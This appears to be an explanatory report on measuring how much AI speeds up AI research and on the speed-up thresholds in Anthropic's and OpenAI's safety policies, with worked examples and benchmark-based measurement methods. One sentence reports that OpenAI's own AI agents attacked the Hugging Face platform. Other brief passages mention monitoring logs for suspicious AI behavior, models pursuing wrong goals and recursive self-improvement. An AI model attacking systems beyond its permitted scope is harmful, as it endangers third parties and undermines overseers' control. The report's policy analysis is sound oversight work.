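# Measuring how much AI speeds up AI research, and using the speed-up as a trigger

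## What the multiplier is and why it has been proposed as a trigger

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) use their existing AI systems to help build the next ones. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a report from the small research institute Forethought, lists writing code, analyzing research papers and generating training data among the research and development (R&D) tasks that AI already assists with. The multiplier is how many times faster AI progress is with this help than it would be without it. A multiplier of 1 means the help makes no difference, and a multiplier of 2 means developers make as much progress in one year as they would in two years without it.

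Some people want to use the multiplier as a *trigger*, a measured condition that obliges a developer or a government to act, for example by pausing development, as soon as the condition holds. OpenAI and Anthropic have written speed-up figures into their safety policies. But people use "multiplier", and looser phrases such as "twice as fast", for several different quantities, and a company can score high on one and low on another in the same month.

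### Where AI progress comes from

A developer can improve its models by training them with more computing power, or *compute*. Forethought's example is OpenAI's GPT-3, which was essentially a scaled-up GPT-2. GPT-3 could hold a conversation, translate and write working code, while GPT-2's output was mostly incoherent. A developer can also get more out of the same compute with better model designs, training procedures and data, and with better prompts and tools around the finished model. *Capability progress* is the improvement in what a developer's best models can do, from both sources. *Algorithmic progress* is the part that comes from better methods. Many writers call it software progress. Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI, warns that "algorithmic" may be a misnomer, since better data may account for most of the gain.

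Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress by how much less training compute a developer needs to reach a fixed level of performance. If this year's methods match last year's results with half the compute, efficiency has doubled. The best guess in Epoch AI's newsletter is that efficiency grows about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. The pace itself is therefore very uncertain, apart from the question of how much of it is due to AI assistance.

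*Effective compute* is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained from better algorithms. METR (2025), a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, gives the example of a model trained with twice the compute of its predecessor, using algorithms that need half as much compute for the same performance. Its effective compute is four times larger. Progress is easier to count in doublings because they add, so one doubling from compute and one from algorithms make two. The rate of progress is the number of doublings per year.

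The effects of compute and algorithms are harder to separate than this arithmetic suggests, because some methods improve efficiency more at larger scale. In one comparison that Epoch AI discusses, the transformer (the design behind today's language models) was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at a small training scale and 26 times as efficient at a scale 30 times larger. A developer that only scales up its training can therefore appear to have found better algorithms.

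Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* identifies two inputs to algorithmic progress: cognitive labor to design better algorithms, and compute to run the experiments that test them. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) divides the research loop into selecting experiments (having ideas, ranking them, interpreting results) and implementing them (coding, running, monitoring). Today's AI helps more with implementation. It in effect adds labor but not chips, so a researcher whose code is ready in a minute still waits for the experiment to run. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that an AI that speeds up coding about a hundredfold would speed up overall algorithmic progress only about fivefold.

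However, they do not accept that the tasks AI leaves untouched set a hard limit on the speed-up. If implementation takes half of researchers' time and AI does nothing to shorten it, simple accounting implies that progress can at most double. But if AI picks much better experiments, researchers learn more from each one, and progress can more than double. One of the main reasons estimates of the multiplier differ is disagreement over how much scarce compute holds back faster researchers.

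### Researcher uplift, algorithmic multiplier and capability multiplier

*Researcher uplift* is how many times faster researchers would have to work without AI to match what they get done with it. The *algorithmic multiplier* is how many times faster algorithmic progress is with AI assistance than without it. The *capability multiplier* is the same ratio for overall capability progress.

An example shows how much these measures can differ. Suppose that without AI assistance, a developer would gain 10 units a year from better algorithms and 10 from more training compute, where 10 units equal one doubling of effective compute. With AI assistance, it gains 15 from algorithms and still 10 from compute. The algorithmic multiplier is then 15/10, or 1.5, and the capability multiplier is 25/20, or 1.25. Researcher uplift would probably be higher than either, say 2, because some of the extra labor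 is wasted while experiments wait for chips. The company could truthfully claim that AI had doubled its researchers' speed, even though AI had made its models improve only 25% faster.

To double its capability progress through algorithms alone, the same developer would need 40 units a year, 30 of them from algorithms, which requires an algorithmic multiplier of 3. A threshold of "twice as fast" is therefore much harder to meet if it refers to capability progress than if it refers to algorithmic progress.

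The example keeps the compute gain fixed. AI might help to design chips or attract investment, but better hardware takes a long time to produce in quantity, whereas a developer can use a better algorithm in its next training run almost at once. The forecasters METR surveyed, 8 people with AI expertise and 10 generalists with strong forecasting records, also thought physical compute was unlikely to accelerate markedly. They expected the fastest gains in the methods developers apply after a model's main training run.

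The *observed speed-up*, meaning the recent rate of progress divided by an earlier *baseline rate*, can misstate AI's contribution when compute growth changes for other reasons. Suppose a chip shortage cuts the developer's compute gain from 10 units to 5 in the year when AI lifts the gain from algorithms from 10 to 15. Total progress is still 20 units, so the observed speed-up is 1 and AI appears to have contributed nothing. Yet without AI the year would have brought only 15 units, so the capability multiplier is 20 divided by 15, about 1.33. The 15 is the *counterfactual rate*, the rate at which progress would run today if researchers had no AI assistance, and nobody can observe it. A rush of investment can cause the opposite error, because it produces an observed speed-up even if researchers use no AI.

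Published definitions differ on this point. Kokotajlo and Lifland define the multiplier against a counterfactual, as the number of weeks researchers without AI would need to match one week of algorithmic progress with AI, with compute held nearly constant. In the counterfactual, researchers may not use systems from after 2024 to speed up their work, but they may still experiment on AI models and train on AI-generated data, since that was already ordinary practice. If AI systems make discoveries that unaided humans never would, the multiplier is infinite, and Kokotajlo and Lifland say they are not sure how to handle this.

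METR, by contrast, asked its forecasters about an observed speed-up in effective compute. They estimated the chance that some two-year period before 2029 would bring as large a relative increase as the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. The median expert gave this threefold acceleration a 20% chance and the median generalist 8%. Although METR had worked hard on the wording, it found signs that some participants had understood the concepts differently.

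### Why a pause needs a trigger, and why some would measure speed

A proposal to pause AI development has to say when the pause begins. An immediate pause requires agreement that present systems are already too dangerous, but people who disagree about that can still commit to pausing when a future condition is met, provided they can recognize when that happens. MacAskill (2026), for instance, proposes that the United States commit to halting frontier development for one month once the world crosses a defined threshold at the start of an *intelligence explosion*, a period in which AI rapidly improves AI. Governments would use the month to begin drafting treaties.

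Such a threshold can be set at a fixed level of capability, but the protection it offers then depends on how long developers need to get from that level to something gravely dangerous. *AI breakout time* proposes setting the threshold so that a skilled and well-funded team would still need at least some minimum time to get there, and lowering it when necessary, because existing models speed up work on their successors. At ten times today's pace, a year's worth of progress would take about five weeks, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026). A company that ran its safety tests once a quarter would then go two and a half years' worth of progress, at today's pace, between tests.

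Tom Davidson (2025), in *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress*, argues that dependence on compute has slowed the race between companies. They have to wait for new chips or new money, and each can judge roughly how fast a rival is moving by how many chips it has. Rapid algorithmic progress would let companies speed up without more chips and make it harder for rivals to judge their pace. Companies that fear falling behind grow less careful. Such progress would also weaken the many regulatory proposals that rely on tracking hardware.

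The main alternative is a trigger based on a *share measure*, the fraction of research work, code or decisions that people attribute to AI. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) recommends that companies track, among other things, how researchers divide their time and what share of R&D spending goes to capital, which for an AI company largely means compute, rather than to staff. Usage figures are related evidence. OpenAI (2026) reported that by mid-August its median researcher, ranked by use of AI agents, was using more than $600 of computation a day at the prices customers pay. We can't work out from that figure how much sooner the next model will arrive.

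People who prefer to measure speed can point out that the amount of research AI does may overstate or understate its effect on the pace. AI may do a large share of the work and change the pace little, if the remaining work or the supply of chips slows everything down. It may also change the pace a good deal without doing anything that counts as research. *AIs being bad at AI research says nothing about acceleration* claims that large gains are available from tools that efficiently turn a researcher's instructions into code, even if AI never has an original idea about machine learning. A trigger that waited for autonomous AI researchers would miss those gains. Noahpinion's *Should we pace AI self-improvement?* likewise separates the growing number of research tasks that AI takes over from the effect on the speed of progress, which it treats as less settled.

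Speed has its own weaknesses as a warning. A speed-up can be measured only after it has happened, and it differs from *self-sustaining acceleration*, in which progress keeps getting faster with human labor and compute held fixed, because better AI speeds up the making of better AI. If the multiplier settles at 2, research is faster but no longer accelerating. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, uses a mathematical model to conclude that a system can begin to amplify itself before any acceleration is visible, and that progress can be rapid without self-amplification. This is an argument about what is possible, but it is enough to show that a measured speed-up alone can mislead in either direction.

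### From forecasting models to company policies

The idea began in forecasting. In January 2023 Davidson, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, released a model of AI "takeoff", the transition from AI that can do a modest part of human work to AI that can do all of it. His *Takeoff speeds report* tracks this transition by the percentage of cognitive tasks that AI can readily perform, weighting each task by what people earn from doing it. The model then calculates how fast AI progresses, with progress accelerating as AI takes over research tasks, so that AI can do the next tasks sooner. Astral Codex Ten, a widely read blog, explained this loop to lay readers with the example of a coding assistant that does 1% of the work of making a new AI, and asked what happens as that share grows. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson guessed that automating 20%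 of the cognitive tasks in AI R&D would make progress about 1.3 times as fast, and automating 40% about 1.8 times. He called the size of the effect a "massive uncertainty".

Two years later, in March 2025, Davidson proposed using the speed of progress itself as a trigger, in what he described as a rough research note. He judged AI that makes algorithmic progress three times as fast as in 2020–23 to be extremely dangerous. At that pace, a company that had been halving its compute needs every year would halve them three times in a year, an eightfold gain from training algorithms alone. To leave a margin, he would have companies pause once the pace had doubled, unless they already had strong protective measures. The test is met if three years of progress at the old pace occur within 18 months, a window long enough to make a lucky streak less likely, and the acceleration is plausibly due to AI.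 Because his doubling refers to algorithms, it would amount to a capability multiplier of 1.5 for the developer with 10 units from each source.

Davidson paired the speed-up with a second warning sign, a test of whether AI can carry out a range of AI R&D tasks by itself. He added it because a company would have little time between a twofold and a threefold acceleration if progress jumped suddenly. Either sign would be enough for a pause.

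The phrase "AI R&D progress multiplier" became popular in April 2025 with *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI development for which Kokotajlo and Lifland wrote their forecast. They assigned a multiplier to each of a series of milestones: 5 for an AI that matches the best human coder while running faster and in many copies, 25 for one that does the same for the best researcher, 250 for one vastly better than any researcher, and 2,000 for superintelligence. These are algorithmic multipliers. According to a later disclaimer on the forecast, they rest substantially on intuitive judgment. The same forecasting group published a successor, the *AI Futures timelines and takeoff model*, at the end of 2025.

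Developers' policies now contain similar figures. The critical post *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* reports that OpenAI's figure is a fivefold acceleration lasting several months and Anthropic's is a twofold acceleration. OpenAI's figure may be more permissive, but one cannot tell by how much without knowing which kind of progress each company counts and which baseline it uses.

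## Reading the speed-up thresholds that AI developers have written

Anthropic has reworded its speed-up threshold three times since March 2025. The figure has stayed at two years of progress in one year, but Anthropic has changed what counts as progress and the earlier rate it compares against. OpenAI has set a fivefold speed-up and measures it in a different unit. To apply such a threshold, one needs to know what has to speed up, compared with what, for how long, whether AI must be the cause, and what the developer must do after crossing it.

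### Anthropic's 2025 wording: a thousandfold rise in effective compute

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out how the company handles catastrophic risks from its models. In October 2024 Anthropic added a threshold for AI that can significantly advance AI development, and in March 2025 it split the threshold into two levels. Under *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025), a model reaches AI R&D-4 if it can fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. It reaches AI R&D-5 if it can cause a "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling".

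Anthropic would consider AI R&D-5 reached if it observed or projected that the effective compute of the world's most capable model would grow as much in one year as it did in two average years between early 2018 and early 2024. To estimate an average year's growth, it multiplied three factors: 4.2 for training compute, 2.8 for more efficient algorithms and 3 for improvements that developers make after training. The product is about 35, so two average years multiply effective compute by about 35 × 35, which Anthropic rounds to 1,000. The factor of 3 is an informal estimate. If it were 2, the required growth would be about 550-fold, and if it were 4, about 2,200-fold.

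These figures also show how much AI would have to speed up the search for better methods. If training compute kept growing 4.2-fold a year, better methods would have to contribute a nearly 300-fold gain instead of the usual 8.4-fold (2.8 × 3). That is about 8.2 doublings instead of 3.1, so the algorithmic multiplier would have to be roughly 2.7.

Anthropic described AI R&D-5 as something a model can cause, but its numerical test counts all growth in effective compute, whatever the source, so a surge of investment could help to meet it. Investment alone is unlikely to be enough, because if methods improved at their usual rate, training compute would have to grow about 150-fold in a year. A rival's model could also meet the test, because Anthropic measured progress by the world's most capable model rather than its own.

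Crossing AI R&D-5 would have required Anthropic to adopt at least its ASL-4 (AI Safety Level 4) security standard, which is meant to stop state-level attackers from stealing a model. Anthropic also expected to have to write an "affirmative case", a document that identifies the main risks from a model pursuing the wrong goals and explains how the company has reduced them. The policy was based on a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. However, a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower the required safeguards if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection.

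Anthropic found AI R&D-4, its threshold for automating an entry-level researcher, hard to apply. On February 10, 2026, it concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold, but added that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. Two weeks later, it replaced both AI R&D levels with a single threshold.

### Anthropic's 2026 wordings: from a historical rate to two baselines

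Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), a model reaches the threshold if Anthropic judges that it can "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". The definition uses the same historical period as before, but it drops effective compute and gives no other unit for "AI progress". AI is now clearly the cause, since the model itself has to be able to do the compressing.

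Readers soon pointed out that the phrase was ambiguous. As Anthropic acknowledged, it could mean doubling the rate of progress in AI capabilities or doubling the productivity of researchers. These can differ widely, as in the earlier example, where the developer's researchers worked twice as fast but made only 25% more capability progress.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), effective April 2, specifies that its threshold refers to the rate of capability progress. Doubling that rate means making two years of baseline progress in one year. In Anthropic's example, a developer's training compute and algorithmic efficiency each grow threefold in a normal year, so effective compute grows ninefold. Doubling the rate would require effective compute to grow about 81-fold in a year. If training compute still grew only threefold, algorithmic efficiency would have to grow 27-fold,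 which is three normal years of algorithmic progress in one.

Anthropic made three further changes in April. It added another way to reach the threshold: its models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. It required that automation of research or engineering, rather than more staff or compute, plausibly explain a substantial part of the doubling. And it replaced the 2018–2024 average with the counterfactual rate, which is the rate it would expect "in the absence of significant AI contributions to AI R&D".

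On its website, Anthropic described the rewording as a clarification that did not significantly change the substance, but the policy's changelog mentions "some substantive changes". The new baseline is one of them. Outsiders can try to estimate the 2018–2024 average, which is fixed, but the counterfactual rate changes from year to year, and Anthropic has to infer it from internal evidence that few outsiders can see.

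The current wording dates from July 8, 2026, and Cotra still treated it as the latest in early November. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), progress must be at least twice as fast as Anthropic would expect without significant AI contributions, and at least twice as fast as the fastest extended progress it has observed without them. "Extended" means over at least three model generations, so one unusually large jump cannot set the baseline. In this report's terms, the capability multiplier and the observed speed-up must both be at least 2. Anthropic also tightened the final condition, which now requires that a continued trend seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration. In April, it was enough that the trend "could lead to" it.

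Anthropic explained the change with a case that people had raised in discussion, in which overall AI progress is steady or slowing but Anthropic estimates that it would be far slower without AI. Anthropic decided that this case should not meet the threshold, because other factors might keep slowing progress enough to cancel the help from AI, and progress would then not accelerate. It wants the threshold to mark the start of "dramatic recursive self-improvement", meaning AI that improves AI at an increasing pace, and it admits that this has been difficult to define operationally.

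Suppose a developer gains 7 doublings of effective compute a year, the same as in its best years before AI helped much, but without AI would now gain only 3, because chips are scarce and new ideas are harder to find. The capability multiplier is about 2.3 (7 ÷ 3), and the observed speed-up is 1 (7 ÷ 7). This could have crossed the threshold as written in April, but since the July change it cannot. Anthropic's reasoning is sound as long as these constraints last. If the chip shortage ended, total progress could jump without any further improvement in AI's research ability, and the developer would have had no warning from the threshold while its dependence on AI built up.

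Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarizes the July test as requiring that capability progress be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and that AI automation plausibly be the cause. This is accurate but omits two conditions in the policy. Progress must also be twice as fast as the counterfactual rate, and further acceleration must be likely. The earlier record will often be harder to double than the counterfactual rate, but the omitted conditions matter most to someone arguing that a developer has *not* crossed the threshold, since one unmet condition is enough to show that.

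Under both the April and the July wording, Anthropic may act on what it observes or on what it expects. This lets it respond before a faster trend shows up in finished models, but outsiders cannot check an expectation as they can a benchmark score. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed in a November 2026 share-offering filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Days earlier, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) had called it plausible that the July models were already past the threshold.

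### What crossing the threshold obliges Anthropic to do

Crossing Anthropic's threshold no longer automatically leads to a pause. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* describes the earlier policy as a binary trigger, under which the company would stop training past a threshold unless it could be certain that the AI would be safe. Anthropic dropped that pledge in version 3.0 of the policy, and one executive said that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

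Anthropic intends to carry out the remaining plans whatever its competitors do. It will pursue ambitious security research projects, keep central logs of all critical AI development work, and use AI to search them for threats, including suspicious behavior by employees and AI systems. It will also assess its models' alignment systematically and publish reports on its progress. It aims for its internal testers to become better at getting around its safeguards than all the participants in its bug bounty program combined. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research center GovAI, describes the commitment as pursuing the relevant goals in Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap. Anthropic calls those goals "not hard commitments but rather public goals".

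Anthropic had also begun some of this work well before it announced any crossing. It had launched the security projects by April 2026, and its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it met its goal for internal testing on October 6. So the plans are better understood as a program Anthropic was already running than as measures the threshold triggers.

Anthropic recommends much more for the AI industry as a whole. It says a developer at this threshold should make a strong argument that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe by themselves, and that neither top-tier states nor its own most privileged employees, including the chief executive, could use or steal the models to cause one. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following these recommendations unilaterally.

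Once Anthropic concludes that a model crosses the threshold, the model counts as "highly capable", and two sets of rules apply. Under the first, if Anthropic redacts a published risk report on such a model so heavily that readers cannot properly assess its conclusions, at least one external reviewer must receive a nearly complete version and publish a commentary.

The other two rules depend on what competitors are doing. If Anthropic has developed or will soon develop a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will do so soon, it must delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This duty ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. If Anthropic instead has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or is close to having one, can make that argument, it must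 match their level of protection and delay until it does. Neither rule covers a close race in which some competitors are careless, the situation that prompted Anthropic to drop its old pledge. Anthropic remains free to pause in any circumstances, and says it would "strongly consider" doing so to make its models safer.

Anthropic itself decides whether it has crossed the threshold. Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy, approve the risk reports that address the question.

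### OpenAI's thresholds: an assistant for every researcher, then a fivefold pace

AI self-improvement is one of three kinds of dangerous capability that OpenAI tracks under its *Preparedness Framework*, along with biological and chemical capabilities and cybersecurity. The second version, from April 2025, has two thresholds for self-improvement, High and Critical.

A model reaches High in self-improvement if, compared with how OpenAI's researchers worked in 2024, it helps them as much as giving each of them "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant" would. This threshold is based on help to researchers, so it is closer to researcher uplift than to either multiplier. A company could cross it while its models improved at their usual pace, for example if its researchers were mostly waiting for chips. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on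 the 2025 revision, reaching High in this category requires OpenAI to put security controls in place, while High in biology or cybersecurity also requires safeguards against misuse.

A model can reach Critical in two ways. The framework's "leading indicator" is an AI agent that surpasses humans as a research scientist. Its "lagging indicator" is a speed-up in which the model causes a generational improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 to its o3, in one fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024, "sustainably for several months". OpenAI's example is a generation in four weeks, which implies about 20 weeks per generation in 2024.

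The lagging indicator is about capability progress, because a generation of models reflects both compute and algorithms. The developer in the earlier example gains 10 units a year from each source, so a fivefold pace means 100 units a year. If compute still supplied 10, algorithms would have to supply 90, an algorithmic multiplier of 9. A twofold pace would require a multiplier of 3.

Requiring the speed-up to last several months also delays the alarm. After four months at the fivefold pace, the company would have made as much progress as in 20 months at its 2024 pace. Waiting that long guards against mistaking one lucky release for a trend, but the faster the acceleration, the more capability a developer gains while it waits. The leading indicator is supposed to catch the danger earlier, but it depends on judging whether an AI is a superhuman scientist.

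*OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* argues that nobody could measure the lagging indicator as written. OpenAI doesn't define a generational improvement, gives no way to compare improvements across releases and doesn't say how many months count as several. The objection is fair, because if OpenAI released smaller upgrades more often, someone would have to decide how many of them add up to one step from o1 to o3, and the answer could change the measured speed-up severalfold. OpenAI also requires the model to cause the improvement, but offers no method for separating the model's contribution from that of additional chips.

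On paper, crossing OpenAI's Critical threshold has a more drastic consequence than anything in Anthropic's current policy. OpenAI is to halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. So the pause lasts only until OpenAI has written a standard that it finds satisfactory. OpenAI had not yet worked out these safeguards when it published the framework in 2025.

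All of this may change. In August 2026, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was revising the framework. The immediate cause was cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published the same day, cited an attack by the company's own AI agents on the AI platform Hugging Face and early evidence that OpenAI's next model might reach the Critical threshold for cyber capabilities.

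The companies wrote these figures and can change them. Anthropic calls its policy voluntary, and its board can approve a new version that takes effect on the day of publication. Both companies deal with legal requirements in separate documents. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, addresses California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

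### One case under six thresholds

A hypothetical developer makes the world's most capable models. Between 2018 and 2024, effective compute grew by an average of 5 doublings a year. The developer's own best rate over three generations, before AI helped much, was 7 doublings a year, in 2024. This year it gains 11 doublings. Without AI it would gain 5, with 2 from compute and 3 from algorithms. AI raises the gain from algorithms to 9. The developer's models cannot yet replace its research staff.

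The developer has crossed Anthropic's 2025 threshold of about 1,000-fold growth, since 11 doublings is about 2,000-fold. It has also crossed the February 2026 threshold, which is twice the historical average of 5 doublings, and the April threshold, which is twice the counterfactual rate, also 5. It has not crossed the July threshold, which is 14 doublings, twice its record. It also has not reached OpenAI's Critical speed-up, which would take 35 doublings a year, five times its 2024 pace. It has almost certainly reached OpenAI's High threshold, because algorithmic progress three times as fast implies far more help than one assistant per researcher.

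Given these results, Anthropic's 2025 policy would have required security strong enough to stop state-level attackers, but under the July 2026 wording the same results would not even qualify the developer's models as "highly capable".

| Threshold | What must speed up, and by how much | Baseline | Period | Must AI be the cause? | What crossing requires |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.1 (March 2025) | Effective compute of the world's most capable model, 2× (about 1,000-fold growth in a year) | Average rate, early 2018 to early 2024 | One year, observed or projected | Yes in the definition, but the numerical test counts all growth | At least ASL-4 security, and probably an affirmative case |
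| Anthropic, version 3.0 (February 2026) | "AI progress", 2×, with no unit given | 2018–2024 | One year | Yes, a model must be able to cause it | Company safety plans; delay only under the rules on competitors |
| Anthropic, version 3.1 (April 2026) | Aggregate AI capabilities, 2× | Rate expected without significant AI contributions | Annual rate, observed or expected | Plausibly, for a substantial part | As in version 3.0 |
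| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | Aggregate AI capabilities, 2× | Both the rate expected without significant AI contributions and the fastest such rate observed over at least three model generations | Annual rate, observed or expected | Plausibly, for a substantial part, with further acceleration likely | As in version 3.0 |
| OpenAI, High (April 2025) | Help to researchers, equal to one mid-career engineer each | Researchers' 2024 baseline | None given | Yes | Security controls |
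| OpenAI, Critical (April 2025), lagging indicator | Generational model improvement, 5× | Pace in 2024 | Several months | Yes, but with no method for testing it | Halt development until OpenAI has specified safeguards |

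## Measuring whether progress has sped up

That example gave the developer's growth rates, but for a real developer, an assessor has to estimate them from its models' scores. The assessor chooses a unit of progress and an earlier period as the baseline, fits a trend to the scores, tests whether any change in the trend is more than noise, and states how uncertain the resulting ratio of growth rates is. That ratio is the observed speed-up. The assessor needs separate evidence to determine how much of it AI assistance caused.

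Anyone can use public data to measure whether progress has sped up, and several groups have. They largely agree that progress sped up in 2024, but they disagree about whether it sped up again in 2026. Part of the disagreement comes from seemingly technical choices that can change the measured speed-up from 1 to 2.5.

### Units of progress

Measured in effective compute, progress is twice as fast if a developer gains twice as many doublings a year. Outsiders have to infer how much of that growth comes from algorithms by comparing released models. For example, OpenAI's small model gpt-oss-20b scores much higher than GPT-3 on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, although OpenAI used about the same compute to train both. Epoch AI uses comparisons like this to estimate efficiency gains of two- to fivefold a year.

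The method requires each model's release date, its score on a test that has stayed in use for years, and its training compute, which companies often keep secret. Researchers therefore have only a handful of points per trend, and some estimates are absurd, such as a 30,000-fold gain in one year. The estimates Epoch AI collected range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year, including error bars. Its own best guess is about 3.3 doublings a year, with an interval from 1 to 5.6, so an outsider checking whether the rate has doubled would start from a baseline that may be three times too high. Developers know their own training compute, so effective compute suits internal assessments better than public ones.

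METR's *time horizon* is how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. Time horizons have grown exponentially, so progress is twice as fast if the doubling time halves. This seems to have happened around 2024. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis from early 2026, puts the earlier doubling time at 7 months and the doubling time since 2024 at about 3.5 months, which is a change from about threefold to tenfold growth a year.

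This unit is easy to understand, but it needs tasks long enough that the best models fail them. One Useful Thing's *30 Months on the Exponential (in Charts)* (2026) reports that AI could do a four-minute task in 2024 and 17 hours of human work by April 2026, after which METR said it could no longer measure accurately. Benjamin Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* estimates a time horizon of about 40 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, but the longest task in METR's set takes 30 hours. When a benchmark saturates like this, progress appears to stop even if it is speeding up.

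A computer also has to be able to grade the tasks. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that this favors clear-cut tasks over messy real work. He points to OpenAI's data on how its own staff use AI. In that data, the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolating METR's chart would suggest. This is good evidence that benchmark horizons overstate what AI can do at work, but weaker evidence about whether progress has sped up, because the four months of data include no earlier growth rate to compare with.

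Progress may also be fastest on tasks that a computer can grade, because developers increasingly use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts and is easiest where a program can check the answer. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong signs of acceleration in three measures dominated by programming and math, but none on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems on which models get five attempts and no outside tools. WeirdML had only about a year of results from before the suspected acceleration, so an acceleration there might have gone undetected. Still, the speed-up may be smaller in work that is hard to grade, which includes some AI research.

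The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is meant to outlast individual benchmarks, which tend to saturate within one to three years. In March 2023, GPT-4 scored 92% on a set of grade-school math problems and 1% on a set of competition problems. By August 2025, GPT-5 scored 91% on the competition problems and 27% on FrontierMath, which is much harder. None of these tests could have tracked the whole climb. Epoch AI links them, and dozens of others, with a formula:

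expected score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The logistic function σ turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. Epoch AI estimates C, D and α together from the results of many models on many benchmarks, and sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 points and GPT-5 gets 150.

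In this unit, progress is twice as fast if the best score rises by twice as many points a year. A point has no meaning outside the index, but the choice of scale doesn't affect this comparison. If Epoch AI had put the two models at 0 and 100 instead, every rate would change by the same factor, and the ratio of two rates would stay the same. The ratio does depend on the index's formula, in which each extra point multiplies a model's odds of success on a given benchmark by a fixed amount. A different formula could give a different speed-up from the same test results. The ratio also depends on which benchmarks still separate the best models. Todd's best guess was that math drives Epoch AI's index at the top end, but he thought agentic coding mattered more for AI's ability to speed up research.

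A commenter on *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index* argues that steady progress is more likely to look steady on the ECI than in time horizons, because the index draws on more, and more varied, data. This makes the ECI the best of these units for outsiders trying to detect a change of pace. Time horizons can serve as a check while their tasks are still hard enough to measure new models.

### Baseline windows

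Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimates that the best ECI score has risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024. That is 90% faster than before, so the earlier rate was about 8 points a year. If a developer now gains 16 points a year, its speed-up is about 2 relative to the earlier rate but about 1 relative to the newer one.

Epoch AI's data support several other baselines. One comes from separating *reasoning models*, which work through a problem in intermediate steps before answering, from the models that came before them. Epoch AI did this in September 2026 and found that the best reasoning models had gained 14 points a year and the best non-reasoning models 6. Another is the average rate of gain from GPT-4 in March 2023 to the record holder in June 2026. This average mixes the slow and fast periods.

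| Baseline | ECI points a year | Observed speed-up of a developer gaining 16 | Points a year needed to double the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best non-reasoning models, March 2023 to February 2025 | 6.4 | 2.5 | 12.8 |
| Best models, December 2021 to April 2024 | 8.3 | 1.9 | 16.7 |
| GPT-4 to the record holder of June 2026 | 11.2 | 1.4 | 22.4 |
| Best reasoning models, September 2024 to June 2026 | 14.2 | 1.1 | 28.4 |
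| Best models, April 2024 to December 2025 | 15.5 | 1.0 | 30.9 |

With unrounded figures, the developer's rate of progress is slightly less than double the rate from December 2021 to April 2024. That earlier rate is uncertain, with a 90% interval of 6 to 11 points a year, so the developer's rate could be anywhere from 1.5 to 2.7 times as high.

A trigger with an old baseline can stay close to firing for a long time. Epoch AI estimates that progress across the whole frontier was 1.85 times as fast from April 2024 to the end of 2025 as it was before, so a twofold trigger based on the earlier rate would have been nearly met throughout that period. Anthropic's July 2026 wording avoids this by also requiring progress to be twice as fast as the fastest rate sustained over an extended period before AI contributed much. A recent baseline can make the measured speed-up too low, because AI may already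 have been speeding up research during the baseline period.

OpenAI's baseline is the pace of progress in 2024, the year the ECI trend changed. On Epoch AI's fit, the frontier gained 8.3 points a year until early April and 15.5 after that, so the average for the year is about 13.5. A pace five times that of early 2024 would be less than three times that of late 2024.

### Fitting the trend and testing for a break

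To find the change in 2024, Epoch AI started with 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025 and kept only the 17 that had the highest score of any model up to that point. Smaller and cheaper models show how widely a capability has spread, not how fast the frontier is moving. Epoch AI then fitted the 17 scores with a single straight line, and also with two straight segments that meet at a break. It tried 5,000 possible dates for the break and kept the one with the smallest squared errors, April 8, 2024.

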